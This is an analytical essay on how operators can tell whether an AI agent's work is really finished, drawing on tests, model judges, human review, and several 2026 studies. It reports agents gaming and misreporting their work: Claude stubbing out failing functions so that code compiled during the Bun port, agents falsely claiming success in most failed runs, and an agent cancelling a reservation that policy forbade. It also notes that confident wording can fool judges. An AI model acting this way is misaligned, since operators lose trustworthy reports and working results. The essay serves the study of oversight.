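Sumner still spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns, and then monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days. At one stage the goal was to get every part of the program to compile, and Claude achieved this partly by replacing functions that had errors with stubs, which are placeholders that do none of the work. If the compiler's exit code had been the only check, the loop would have accepted the stubs. Claude stopped using them after Sumner tightened the instructions.

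Before merging, Sumner also checked by hand that the build servers were running the tests, tried commands on his own machine, and read much of the new code alongside the old. Even after these checks, he was willing only to commit the project to Rust, not yet to release it.

The port relied on other copies of Claude as well as tests and people. At least two copies reviewed each change with instructions to find faults, and they caught memory errors in code that had compiled successfully. Sumner doesn't separate their contribution from that of the tests, so the port doesn't show how well either works alone.

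The tests didn't catch everything. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke afterwards, and the team has since fixed them all. In one case, Claude had copied a check that looked almost identical in both languages. Zig runs the code inside such a check in every build, but Rust drops it from the builds that users receive. As a result, a feature for reloading web pages during development failed for some projects, although it worked in the developers' debug builds.

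In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, reasonably asks why passing a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig version should be enough to accept a million new lines. Part of the answer is that the tests only had to show that the port behaves like the original, which they could do without finding the faults that the two share. But the 19 regressions were differences between the versions, so even this narrower claim went slightly beyond what the tests had established.

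Evidence from use came weeks after the decision to merge. Prisma, a company that runs Bun in its cloud service, tried the Rust version on a memory leak it could reproduce. The old version passed 900 MiB of memory after about 96 repetitions, while the new one peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 repetitions. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison reports that a stable release of Bun followed during the summer. These are level 3 results on Macedo's ladder.

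A port is also an unusually favourable case, because the old program defines what the new one should do. Willison quotes the software developer Paul Dix, who thinks people who point this out undersell the achievement. Dix says AI can produce highly complex software "if you can build a verification system and give proper direction". He may be right, but most operators don't start with 60,000 tests.

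### When the tests are wrong

Even when an operator has tests, they may be faulty. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a widely used benchmark that takes programming tasks from the histories of real projects. A model receives a description of a change and writes the code, and it succeeds if the code passes the tests. The leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

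OpenAI ran an automated filter over the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken. It then had those tasks reviewed in two separate ways. In the first review, agents with access to each task's code investigated it and ran tests, repeating the process several times before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall, and it withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

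Most of the faults fell into four groups. Some tests required implementation details that the instructions never mentioned, so working code failed. Some instructions left out requirements that the hidden tests checked, and others pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. Finally, some tests covered too little of the requested change, so incomplete work passed.

For a completion gate, low coverage is the most worrying of these faults, because it produces false passes. The engineers judged it the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The agents may be less likely than people to notice a missing test. Both figures could be too low, because only flagged tasks got a close review, and the filter that flagged them relied partly on records of failed attempts. A test that accepts bad work doesn't produce those records.

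Overly strict tests do somewhat less harm to an agent working in a loop than to a model taking this benchmark, because the agent can usually read the test's error message and adapt. It loses some time, and its code may get uglier. Low coverage is equally harmful in both settings. OpenAI says many of the overly strict tests exist because programmers wrote them to check one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution. The shop's tests were probably written the same way.

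Operators can at least check their tests, since one that has never failed may be incapable of failing. Macedo recommends running a new test on the faulty code, where it should fail, and again after the repair, when it should pass. This shows that the test can detect one known fault, but not that it can detect faults nobody has thought of, and an agent under pressure to pass may still find a way to do so without doing the task.

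### When nobody has written down what they want

A test can only check what someone has thought to specify, and nobody at the shop had thought of stale prices. Some goals are hard to turn into a test at all. Macedo thinks that goals of pure taste, such as writing "a Nobel-worthy novel", don't belong in a loop, because no reproducible check could end it. OpenAI's advice to avoid vague goals similarly keeps the method reliable partly by excluding tasks on which it would fail. An operator who wants a better-looking checkout page therefore needs another way to judge whether the work is finished.

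A supporter of tests can fairly reply that many vague wants become specific with some effort. OpenAI suggests starting with a plan, or having Codex interview the operator and draft a goal with clear success criteria. The operator should then review and tighten the draft before work begins, a safeguard that Hermes leaves out. An interviewer might ask how quickly a price change has to reach the checkout, and the answer could become a test.

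Letting tests decide moves the operator's judgement to the start of the process. This is often worthwhile, because an hour spent carefully on the tests can be enough to check hundreds of iterations. It works less well for people who only discover what they want by seeing a version they don't like, as with the diagram that lacked a bike shed.

### When the work stops changing

An alternative that needs no written condition is to stop the loop when the work stops changing. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested this on a pair of models, a writer that drafts an answer and a critic that asks for revisions. After each revision, software converts the draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how far the meaning has moved:

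d_t = 1 − cos(e_t, e_{t−1})

Here e_t is the embedding of draft t, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. If two successive drafts mean nearly the same thing, d_t is close to zero. The loop stops when d_t stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row, or after six rounds.

On 60 questions that required combining facts from several passages, this rule used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds. The average quality score was 0.004 lower, a difference well within the noise, but the scores were too noisy to rule out a small loss. The rule looks promising as a way to save money.

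But the rule detects convergence, not completion, because it compares each draft with the previous one and never with the task. It therefore can't distinguish a repeated mistake from a repeated right answer. If the shop's agent could not improve on 135 ms and submitted the same code three times, d_t would be zero for two rounds and the loop would stop.

Shrivastava's results also show that convergence is a poor guide to quality. Picking the best draft for each question in hindsight would have raised the average score from 0.670 to 0.785, but no signal available during the run could identify that draft. The first drafts averaged 0.700, slightly higher than the sixth drafts, though the difference could be chance. Asking models for a verdict didn't help either. A version that waited for the critic's approval before stopping ran all six rounds, and one that also had a judge score every draft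 used more than twice as many tokens as the six-round loop without improving the answers.

The experiment used a small model as writer, critic and judge, and the questions had short answers that often needed only one draft, so the results might differ for longer work. Even then, the formula would not refer to the task. A stagnation rule can nevertheless save an operator from paying for an agent that has stopped making progress, as long as the harness doesn't record the result as a success. Macedo therefore recommends "stalled" as a separate end state, alongside "blocked" and "exhausted".

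## The case for leaving the decision with the operator

When an agent stalls or gets blocked, the harness usually hands the job back to a person. The third position is that the person should also decide whether the work is finished when the agent reports success. Its supporters give four reasons. The operator may know things that the written condition leaves out. Operators often learn what they want only by seeing a result. Somebody has to be accountable for accepting the work. And once someone has accepted a mistake, it may be impossible to undo. A model that could predict the operator's verdict perfectly would address most of these concerns, but not the question of who is accountable.

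### How a review step works

Airflow, an open-source program for scheduling and running data jobs, has a review step of this kind. Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents* describes a process in which the agent produces an output, such as a summary of a quarter's sales, and the run then pauses until a reviewer responds. Since version 3.3, a paused run has used no computing capacity, so a long review only delays the result. Earlier versions kept the run going and had it check for a response every ten seconds.

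The reviewer reads the output in a chat window and can approve it, which ends the review and releases the output. The reviewer can also ask for changes by sending comments to the agent, which then writes a new version. If the reviewer rejects the output, the task fails. If the team has allowed retries, the next attempt discards the comments and starts from scratch.

By default, the reviewer sees at most five outputs. They can ask for changes to the first four but have to approve or reject the fifth. The team can also set a time limit for the whole review. If time runs out, the task fails, so no output is approved without the reviewer's decision.

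When crash recovery is on, Airflow also ties each comment to the output it was about. If a retry produces different text, the reviewer has to look again, and Airflow drops any comments from later rounds.

Reviewers can also respond from a general page of pending actions, which has an Approve button but doesn't show the output. The chat window shows only the output and the earlier comments. An operator who reviewed the shop's checkout there would read the agent's claim that latency is below 120 ms, but would have to look elsewhere to find out that the agent never ran the benchmark. Although the operator knows what the shop wants, they may know less than a model judge about what the agent did.

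### What nobody wrote down

A model judge can compare the work only with what it can read. This is a reason to ask the operator only if instructions often leave out something important and the judge has no other way to learn it.

Instructions often leave out requirements. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, had annotators read 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the opening instruction lacked a requirement that later proved necessary. But the annotators thought the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later, for example from error messages or the state of the project. By their judgment, then, a model could not have inferred roughly half of these requirements before the user stated them.

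Their running example also involves a checkout. Payments keep timing out, and the operator asks the agent to add a retry. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so a retry would charge customers twice. The operator didn't know this and would probably have approved the work. In this case, a model that read the logs would be better than the operator at deciding whether the work was finished.

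Current models often fail to use such evidence. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project. The opening instruction included at most two of these, and in 39% of the tasks it included none. When eight frontier models were given all five requirements at the start, they succeeded on 61% to 83% of the tasks. When they received only the opening instruction, their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 64.1% to 10.9%.

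An audit of 100 failures, some by weaker models, traced 72 to mishandled evidence. In 21, the agent never fixed a violation that a test it ran had printed. These agents were doing the work themselves, and a separate judge might do better. The results also show how much a fuller specification helps, if the operator knows enough to write one.

An agent can also ask before it starts. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the improvement its answer is expected to bring:

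V(a | h) = E_o[max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o]] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is the answer, and U(y) is how much the user values result y. The first term is the best result the assistant can expect to deliver with the answer, and the second is the best it can expect without it. Asking the shop whether prices may be a day old is worth a lot because the answer rules out the cache, while asking what to name the new index is worth almost nothing.

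In one study, researchers trained a small model to ask useful questions about the images people wanted, and tested it with 76 people in 456 sessions. Compared with the untrained model, it helped people get significantly closer to a reference image with significantly fewer questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports a similar result for programming. Its trained model matched GPT-5's performance while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1, although a simulated user gave the answers.

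Asking questions therefore recovers part of what the operator left out, as long as the agent thinks to ask and the operator knows the answer. People in the image study could answer because they had a picture to aim for, but the owner who asked for payment retries could not have said whether timed-out payments had gone through.

A judge might learn more about what the operator wants from a record of past preferences, especially if it includes ratings and settings as well as behaviour, since many different goals could explain the same behaviour. But such records go out of date. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes how users and chatbots shape each other, so that neither is the same at the 500th interaction as at the tenth. Current systems also almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a firm one, according to *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026). If the shop once tolerated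 day-old prices during a busy sale, a judge could easily mistake that for the shop's policy.

### Finding out by looking

Some preferences aren't in any record because the operator hasn't formed them yet. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft feels wrong, but the user can't say why. When the assistant asks what tone they want, they don't know. One draft is too emotional and the next is too distant. The user realises only after several more turns that they want something restrained but revealing.

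Kim and colleagues represent this as a set of requirements that grows during the conversation:

I_0 ⊆ I_1 ⊆ … ⊆ I_T

I_0 is the set of requirements the user can state at the start, and I_T is the set they can state at the end. A requirement joins the set only when the assistant shows an example of it or asks about it specifically, so a completion condition written before the work starts can contain no more than I_0. A judge could check that condition correctly and still pass an essay that the user would reject as soon as they saw it.

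In simulations, Kim and colleagues told a Llama model to help users discover what they wanted. Its discovery score on drawing tasks fell from 45.6% to 40.0%, because it mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. A Qwen model with the same instructions offered concrete options instead, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. This is weak evidence about people, because Kim and colleagues designed the simulated users to be unable to answer such questions. In a more convincing study, 75 crowdworkers doing writing tasks were more satisfied with models trained to help them discover what they wanted, and finished sooner.

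Even so, people who learn what they want by looking don't always need to see finished work. A designer might show a shop owner three rough versions of a new checkout page, let the owner pick one, and have a model check the final page against it. The argument supports reviewing each iteration only if the operator learns something from the real result that a sketch wouldn't have shown. That seems common in writing and design, and much less common when the goal is to get latency below 120 ms.

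The formula also doesn't account for people who change their minds, because it only ever adds requirements to the set. When operators change their minds, their earlier approvals would mislead a judge, which strengthens the case for asking them again. Kim and colleagues complicate that case by raising the possibility that people with no initial direction may build their preferences out of whatever the assistant shows them. The operator would still approve the work, but the agent would have influenced what they approve.

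### Who answers for the work

Even if a model always predicted the operator's verdict correctly, someone might object to letting it accept the work, because predicting that a person would sign a contract isn't the same as having their signature.

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, leave the decision about AI-generated code with the person who submits it. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify, among other things, that they have the right to submit their work. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add that line, on the grounds that only humans can legally make the certification. The person submitting the code must review everything the AI generated and take full responsibility for it. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the rule follows a 2025 summit where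 human accountability for patches emerged as non-negotiable.

The kernel's developers let an AI assistant make some judgements about whether its work is finished. Under their rules, an assistant that finds a bug must also write a fix, because one that can find a bug can almost always fix it. It must build and verify the fix, discard it if it doesn't work, and state anything it couldn't test. But it must then hand the result to a person for review and may never send anything itself.

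Haryanto, in *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, draws a related distinction for fields like finance and medicine between alignment, which shapes how a model tends to behave, and admissibility, which requires proof that someone authorised a particular action. Haryanto proposes, but has not tested, a system in which an accountable person or institution writes a mandate that sets limits and an expiry date and names whoever handles exceptions. The agent can't write or change the mandate. For example, a finance agent might be allowed to recommend spending while the company has at least six months of cash left, but otherwise have to stop and refer the matter to the chief financial officer.

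This proposal supports having an accountable person, but it weakens the case for reviewing every job. Actions within the mandate go ahead without anyone's approval, after a check against fixed rules and another by a language model. The person who wrote the mandate presumably still answers for them. A review at the end of each job is justified only if that person can't accept work in advance, for example by ruling that any change may go live if it passes certain tests. The kernel's developers don't allow that for contributions, but a shop owner could reasonably allow it for checkout code.

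This objection still applies when the model has fuller specifications, answers to questions asked at the start, and records of past preferences. These help the model predict what the operator would say, but the operator has to authorise it separately to say so on their behalf.

Having the authority to accept work also doesn't mean that a person reviews it carefully. Haryanto opens with the example of a $440,000 report by the consulting firm Deloitte. The Australian government had every right to accept the report's recommendations, and did so before it emerged that the report contained citations invented by AI.

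### Errors that nobody can undo

A false pass does little harm if someone can reverse it the next morning. If no one can, an extra check by the operator may be worthwhile, even when it adds little to what the tests and the judge have found.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare, but a long job could still include one. *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (gu-log, 2026), a blog post about an Anthropic study of how people use agents, gives a second-hand figure of 0.8%. At that rate, if irreversible actions were spread evenly, a job with 100 actions would have a roughly 55% chance (1 − 0.992^100) of including at least one. In practice, they probably cluster in a few kinds of work.

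Many of these actions happen while the agent is still working, so a completion gate can't prevent them. If the agent deletes the shop's only copy of its order history, the operator can't get it back by rejecting the job an hour later. Permission prompts are a better safeguard against such actions. Irreversibility is a reason for operators to review finished work only if accepting the work triggers the irreversible step, such as emailing every customer. The operator must also be able to spot the error before accepting the work, which the owner who asked for payment retries could not have done.

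Operators can often make acceptance less final. The shop could release the new checkout to 1% of its customers, keep the old version ready and refund anyone who pays the wrong price. A false pass would then do much less harm, so leaving the verdict to a model would be less risky. This doesn't work for everything, since the shop can't take back an email once customers have read it.

### In the loop, on the loop and outside it

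An operator can keep control without inspecting every result. *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026), an article on Martin Fowler's site, separates two loops. In the "why loop", people turn ideas into working software and revise the ideas as they learn. The "how loop" produces the code, tests and designs this requires.

A person outside the loop runs only the why loop and lets agents produce the software by any method. People usually call this "vibe coding". A person in the loop checks the work as the agent produces it, perhaps reading every line, as Airflow's reviewer checks every output. Being on the loop usually means monitoring the agent, with the power to intervene, but Morris uses the phrase for the more active job of building and managing the loop itself.

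Morris objects to staying in the loop because agents generate code faster than people can inspect it, so the person becomes a bottleneck. It is better to improve whatever produced the bad output. An operator in the loop who finds the stale prices tells the agent to fix the cache. An operator on the loop, in Morris's sense, adds a test that changes a price and then buys something, and every later job has to pass it.

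Experienced users seem to move towards monitoring. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, citing the Anthropic study, puts full automatic approval at roughly 20% among people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions and at over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they do so when something seems unusual. These figures are about approving actions, though, not accepting finished work.

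The EU's AI Act also requires something closer to monitoring. Under its rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to understand and monitor a high-risk system, override its output and stop it. The rule does not require them to approve each iteration. The high-risk duties were postponed this year. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 in listed fields, such as employment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

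Morris would eventually have agents improve the loop too, first by recommending changes and later by applying those that score well enough. Morris suspects this will look much like leaving people out of the loop for standard, frequent work. People would still run the why loop, because "we're the ones who want what it produces".

But someone has to notice a fault before anyone can improve the loop to prevent it. Morris suggests feeding agents data from live use, which might reveal the stale prices without anyone at the shop inspecting the checkout, but by then customers would already have paid those prices.

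## Whether judges can tell finished work from work that only looks finished

People who would let a model decide assume that it can usually spot unfinished work when the record contains the evidence. Several groups tested this in 2026 by comparing judges' verdicts with the contents of a database or with people's labels, and their results varied widely. In one study, the judge passed about nine in ten of the jobs that people had failed, while the judge in another study passed none of the 60 tasks that people had failed.

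### Judges that believe the closing message

Advani, who sorted failed customer-service runs into false successes and honest failures, also tested whether model judges could catch the false successes. The runs came from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, where software decides whether a run succeeded by comparing the final database with the correct one. Advani tested the judges on 295 of the 9,876 runs, split about equally among real successes, false successes and honest failures.

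Five models judged these runs under five sets of instructions. In the simplest, the judge read the whole transcript and decided whether the task was complete. In another, it went through the transcript turn by turn, and in a third, it had a checklist of five things to verify. The fourth version removed the agent's final message, and the fifth removed everything the agent had written, leaving only the user's requests and the tool output.

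Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest AUROC for telling false successes from real ones, 0.64 (guessing would score 0.5), when it was not shown the final message. Every other combination of judge and instructions scored between 0.46 and 0.61. Advani also gave three of the judges the benchmark's full task specification, which even the agent had not seen, and the best score was 0.63. Advani concludes that "judges do not lack information, they fail to use it." That is a little strong, because the specification may have helped. Sonnet scored only 0.58 on the whole transcript without it, although with about 200 runs in each comparison, a difference of that size could also be chance.

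Advani's explanation is that judges treat confident language as evidence. Three of the judges gave "completed" scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, that were 0.27 to 0.36 higher when a run's last message claimed success than when it admitted failure. Given a failed run that claimed success and one that admitted failure, judges rated the second as more likely to have failed about 70% to 82% of the time, depending on the model and its instructions. Advani treats this ranking as backwards, but a good judge should reject both runs because both failed. The result does show that judges detect failure much more easily when the agent admits it, which is when the operator least needs a judge.

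More reasoning by the agent didn't prevent false claims. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, falsely claimed success in 79% of its failures, the highest share of any model tested, compared with 13% for GPT-5.2. It tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. A judge that reads such a transcript sees an argument that the work is finished as well as the claim that it is.

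Advani repeated the experiment on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. When these agents finish, they write either "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani could label false success without interpreting any prose. The agents reported success in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a report. Three judges read lists of the API calls from 200 of the runs, and the best AUROC was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

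This second figure is weak evidence about whether judges can recognize finished work. All 200 runs had failed, half with a false claim and half with an honest report, so a perfect completion judge would have answered "not complete" every time and had no reason to rank one run above another. The tau2-bench figure covers both finished and unfinished work, but four of its five judges (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) came out in 2024 or early 2025. The result is therefore good evidence against using those models as completion judges, but weaker evidence about current models.

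### What a simple classifier can learn

A method that takes much less compute did better on the same runs. Advani trained classifiers on the words and word pairs in each run, weighted so that common words count for less. The classifiers separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks they hadn't seen in training. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. On AppWorld, a classifier that used the sequence of API calls reached 0.95, though again it was only separating false claims of success from honest reports of failure.

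If people reviewed only the 10% of customer-service runs that the tau2-bench classifier rated most suspect, they would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% if the best judge picked the runs. The classifier also takes about a millisecond per run, while a judge takes about four seconds. But half of the runs the classifier flags would be fine, so Advani recommends using it to choose which runs a person should look at, not to decide alone.

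The classifier also needs labelled examples from the same kind of work. When it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, it scored below 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind brought the score back up to between 0.79 and 0.83. An airline with thousands of similar conversations could easily collect that many, but the online shop whose agent is trying to cut checkout latency has only one job of that kind, so it has no examples to train on.

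The classifier might have learned only the phrases that Advani used to label false success. To check, Advani trained a version on everything except the final message, and its AUROC fell only from 0.934 to 0.924 (on an easier test, in which the same tasks could appear in training). The rest of the run therefore also helps to identify false success, but only through how failed runs usually read, and agents could learn to write differently. When Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, 20% to 25% of the verdicts flipped, for both classifiers and judges.

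### A judge that agrees with itself

In a large-scale test, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found that running a judge twice on the same job to see whether its verdict changes tells an operator almost nothing about whether the verdict is right.

Im ran agents built on GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini, on 90 airline and retail tasks from tau2-bench, in 2,160 runs altogether. GPT-4.1-mini then judged each run twice from the transcript, which included the tool calls and shortened versions of their results. It gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of runs but matched the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2%.

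Measurement researchers call the first property reliability, or consistency, and the second validity, meaning that a test measures what it is supposed to. This judge was consistent mostly because it passed almost everything. From Im's counts, it passed 2,065 of the 2,160 runs (95.6%), including 929 of the 1,007 that the benchmark failed. A judge that passed 95.6% of runs at random would repeat its own verdict 92% of the time. A majority vote over several calls wouldn't help, since the votes would mostly repeat the same mistake.

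In one of them, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent does so even though the airline's policy doesn't allow it. The conversation ends politely, and the judge passes the run. The judge could see the cancellation in the transcript without inspecting the database, but it needed to work out that the policy didn't allow it.

The benchmark's scoring can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs without seeing the benchmark's answers or any judge's verdict. They decided separately whether the agent had handled the task correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. Im weighted the sample so the results would represent all 2,160 runs.

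The judge agreed with the human labels on whether the task had been handled correctly 58.4% of the time. A rule that passed every run would have agreed 56.8% of the time. Im reports 39.9% false passes and 1.8% false fails. Both must be shares of all runs, because they and the agreement rate add up to about 100%, although Im describes the first as a share of the runs that people failed. People failed about 43% of runs, so the judge passed roughly 92% of those, which matches its record against the benchmark.

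The benchmark's scoring agreed with the human labels 81.8% of the time, and it failed correct work slightly more often than it passed incorrect work. It failed 9 of the 55 runs that the annotators had found correct in every respect. AgentRewardBench (2025), an earlier study of web agents, found a similar problem. As Im describes it, experts reviewed 1,302 runs, and the study used their labels to test 12 model judges and the benchmarks' fixed rules, which under-reported success. Fixed rules are still a useful standard for testing a judge, but when a judge passes work that the rules fail, the judge may be right and the rules too rigid.

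### A stronger judge and the rulebook

GPT-4.1-mini is a small, old model, and it didn't have the airline's policy. Im therefore tested two larger models on the 120 labelled runs, with and without the policy document, and let all the judges read the full transcripts. For comparison, Im used a rule that calls no model. It compares whether a task should have changed the database with whether the agent did.

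In the table, the share of failed runs passed is Im's false-pass figure divided by 43.2%, the share of runs that people failed. The share of correct runs failed is the false-fail figure divided by 56.8%, the share that people passed. A forbidden write is a database change in a task where the agent should have changed nothing. The annotators confirmed 11 forbidden writes.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people on the task | Failed runs it passed | Correct runs it failed | Forbidden writes it passed |
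|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60% | 89% | 2% | 10 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 62% | 89% | 0% | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 77% | 9% | 9 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 62% | 79% | 8% | 10 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 30% | 23% | 6 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58% | 0% | 74% | 0 of 11 |
| Database rule, no model | 77% | 50% | 3% | 0 of 11 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 82% | 16% | 20% | 0 of 11 |

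Giving GPT-4.1-mini the full transcript or the policy made little difference. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer reasoning model, was clearly better. Without the policy, it passed 30% of the failed runs, compared with 89% for GPT-4.1-mini, but it also rejected nearly a quarter of the correct ones. It still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden writes.

With the policy, Sol caught every forbidden write but became far too strict, failing 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators had found correct in every respect, compared with 11 without the policy. Part of this may come from a difference in standards, because the annotators had agreed to count a run as compliant if it ended in a state that the policy allowed, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake on the way. A model that applies the policy literally would not make that exception, so some of those 40 runs may contain real breaches that the annotators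 chose to forgive.

The database rule caught all 11 forbidden writes without calling a model, a result Im emphasizes. It could not have missed any, because Im defines a forbidden write partly by whether the task expected a change, which is exactly what the rule checks. A fairer test is the 53 runs in which the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. The rule caught 24 of these, Sol caught 34 without the policy, and the benchmark's scoring caught 40. In most of the cases the rule missed, the agent was right to change something but changed the wrong thing or did it at the wrong time.

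The rule also requires someone to specify, for each kind of request, whether the database should change. An airline could do that for cancellations. The rule and Sol were too close in overall agreement about the task to tell which was better.

### Judges that matched people's labels

Other recent studies found judges that agreed with people most of the time. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer through its screen, mouse, keyboard and command line. The tasks run across several applications and can take more than a hundred steps. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge and checked its verdicts against people's on 80 tasks.

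People passed 20 of the 80 tasks. The judge passed 15 of those 20 and no others, so it made no false passes and five false fails, a quarter of the tasks that people passed. Cohen's kappa was 0.82. Each task had three runs and counted as a success if any of them succeeded, so the judge had to reject all 180 runs of the 60 failed tasks. If those runs were independent, an underlying false-pass rate above 2% would be unlikely. But runs of the same task often fail in the same way, so it is safer to treat the 60 tasks as the sample, which allows a rate of up to about 5%.

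The instructions for this judge guard against several of the problems that Advani found. They tell the judge to mark one rubric item at a time and ignore everything else. The judge has to cite particular steps, tool output or screenshots, and a claim that appears only in the agent's final message doesn't count as evidence. The judge must also fail an item that the agent met and later undid. When one agent miscounted ten award categories as nine and ordered nine trophies, the order itself would have looked normal, but a judge with a rubric item that specifies ten trophies only has to compare two numbers.

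Hu and colleagues also measured how well two people agreed with each other on a larger set of runs. For both agents in the 80-task test, the agreement figures (97.7% and 89.2%) and the kappas are identical to those for the judge. If these figures are right, the judge agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. But identical results from separate comparisons would be an odd coincidence, so that conclusion needs an independent check.

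*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated iPhone with 130 tasks that leave out something the user cares about. A user might ask for a table at "my usual restaurant" tomorrow without giving the time or the number of guests. The agent can find the restaurant in a log of the user's past activity but has to ask a simulated user for the rest.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, marked each run against a rubric written for the task. On 100 runs, it agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of the individual criteria and on whether the whole task had succeeded in 97.0% of cases, with a kappa of 0.94. Agreement on whole tasks can be higher because one failed criterion is enough to fail a task, so a disagreement about another criterion in the same run doesn't change the overall result. Results were consistent when Gemini 3.7 Flash judged instead, so the agreement is less likely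 to have depended on one developer's model.

Many of the failures on this benchmark look finished. Claude Opus 5, the best agent tested, met 91.6% of the criteria for carrying out the requested actions but fully succeeded on only 47.7% of tasks, mostly because it made choices the user would not have made. In one run, a user hadn't given dates for a round trip, and the agent booked it using the dates the app had filled in. The judge could recognise such errors because Ning and colleagues had given it the simulated user's hidden profile and the intended answers. The agent didn't have these, and a judge in an ordinary harness wouldn't either.

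*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.9% agreement between two experts in an audit of its benchmark of 842 professional tasks, but this figure doesn't compare a judge with people. It is how often the experts' ratings of the quality of the tasks and rubrics were within one point of each other on a five-point scale. Both experts' ratings averaged about 4.5, which left little room for frequent differences of more than a point.

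SkillForgeBench illustrates how unfinished work can look nearly finished. With written guidance on how to do the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 met 85.7% of the criteria for the final result on average, but it met all of them on only 40.9% of tasks. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 70.0% and 12.6%. Agents of very different ability were about equally good at producing the deliverable and differed mainly in the details. A judge that relies on a general impression would see a report that exists and is mostly right. These scores also come from a model judge, so they include its mistakes, but the gap between meeting most criteria and meeting all of them is too large for a few marking errors to explain.

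### Why the results differ

The studies that compare judges with people on whole tasks differ in several ways at once. The kappas in the first two rows below were calculated from Im's published figures, and the researchers reported those in the other two rows themselves.

| Study | Judge | What the judge had besides the run | Share of failures | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Im | GPT-4.1-mini | The customer's instructions | 43% | 0.10 |
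| Im | GPT-5.6 Sol | The customer's instructions | 43% | 0.46 |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra | A rubric | 75% | 0.82 |
| Ning and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | A rubric and the intended answers | About half | 0.94 |

Perhaps the successful judges saw what the agent had done, while the others saw only what it said it had done. The evidence a judge sees does matter in some cases. GPT-5.5's official full-pass rate is 45.1% on MyPCBench, the collection of desktop tasks from which CUA-Recovery is built. When Hu and colleagues had the judge read terminal output and tool calls as well as screenshots, the figure rose to 85.0%, though part of that rise comes from counting a task as passed if any of three runs succeeded. But an agent that works through the command line leaves little on the screen, so a judge that relies on screenshots can reject finished work.

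Judges need to see the evidence, but access to it can't explain the whole split, because some judges had much of it and still reached the wrong verdict. Im's judges could read the tool calls and their results, including the forbidden cancellation, and still passed the work. Advani removed everything the agents had written, leaving judges only the users' requests and the tools' output, and no judge scored above 0.61.

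The share of failures in the sample explains even less of the gap, most of which remains after correcting for it. It does affect raw agreement, because a judge that passes nearly everything agrees with people more often when most of the work is good. If GPT-4.1-mini had made errors at the same rates on a sample with 75% failures, like the one in CUA-Recovery, its agreement would have fallen to about 33%. If the CUA-Recovery judge had kept its error rates on a sample like Im's, it would still have agreed with people about 86% of the time.

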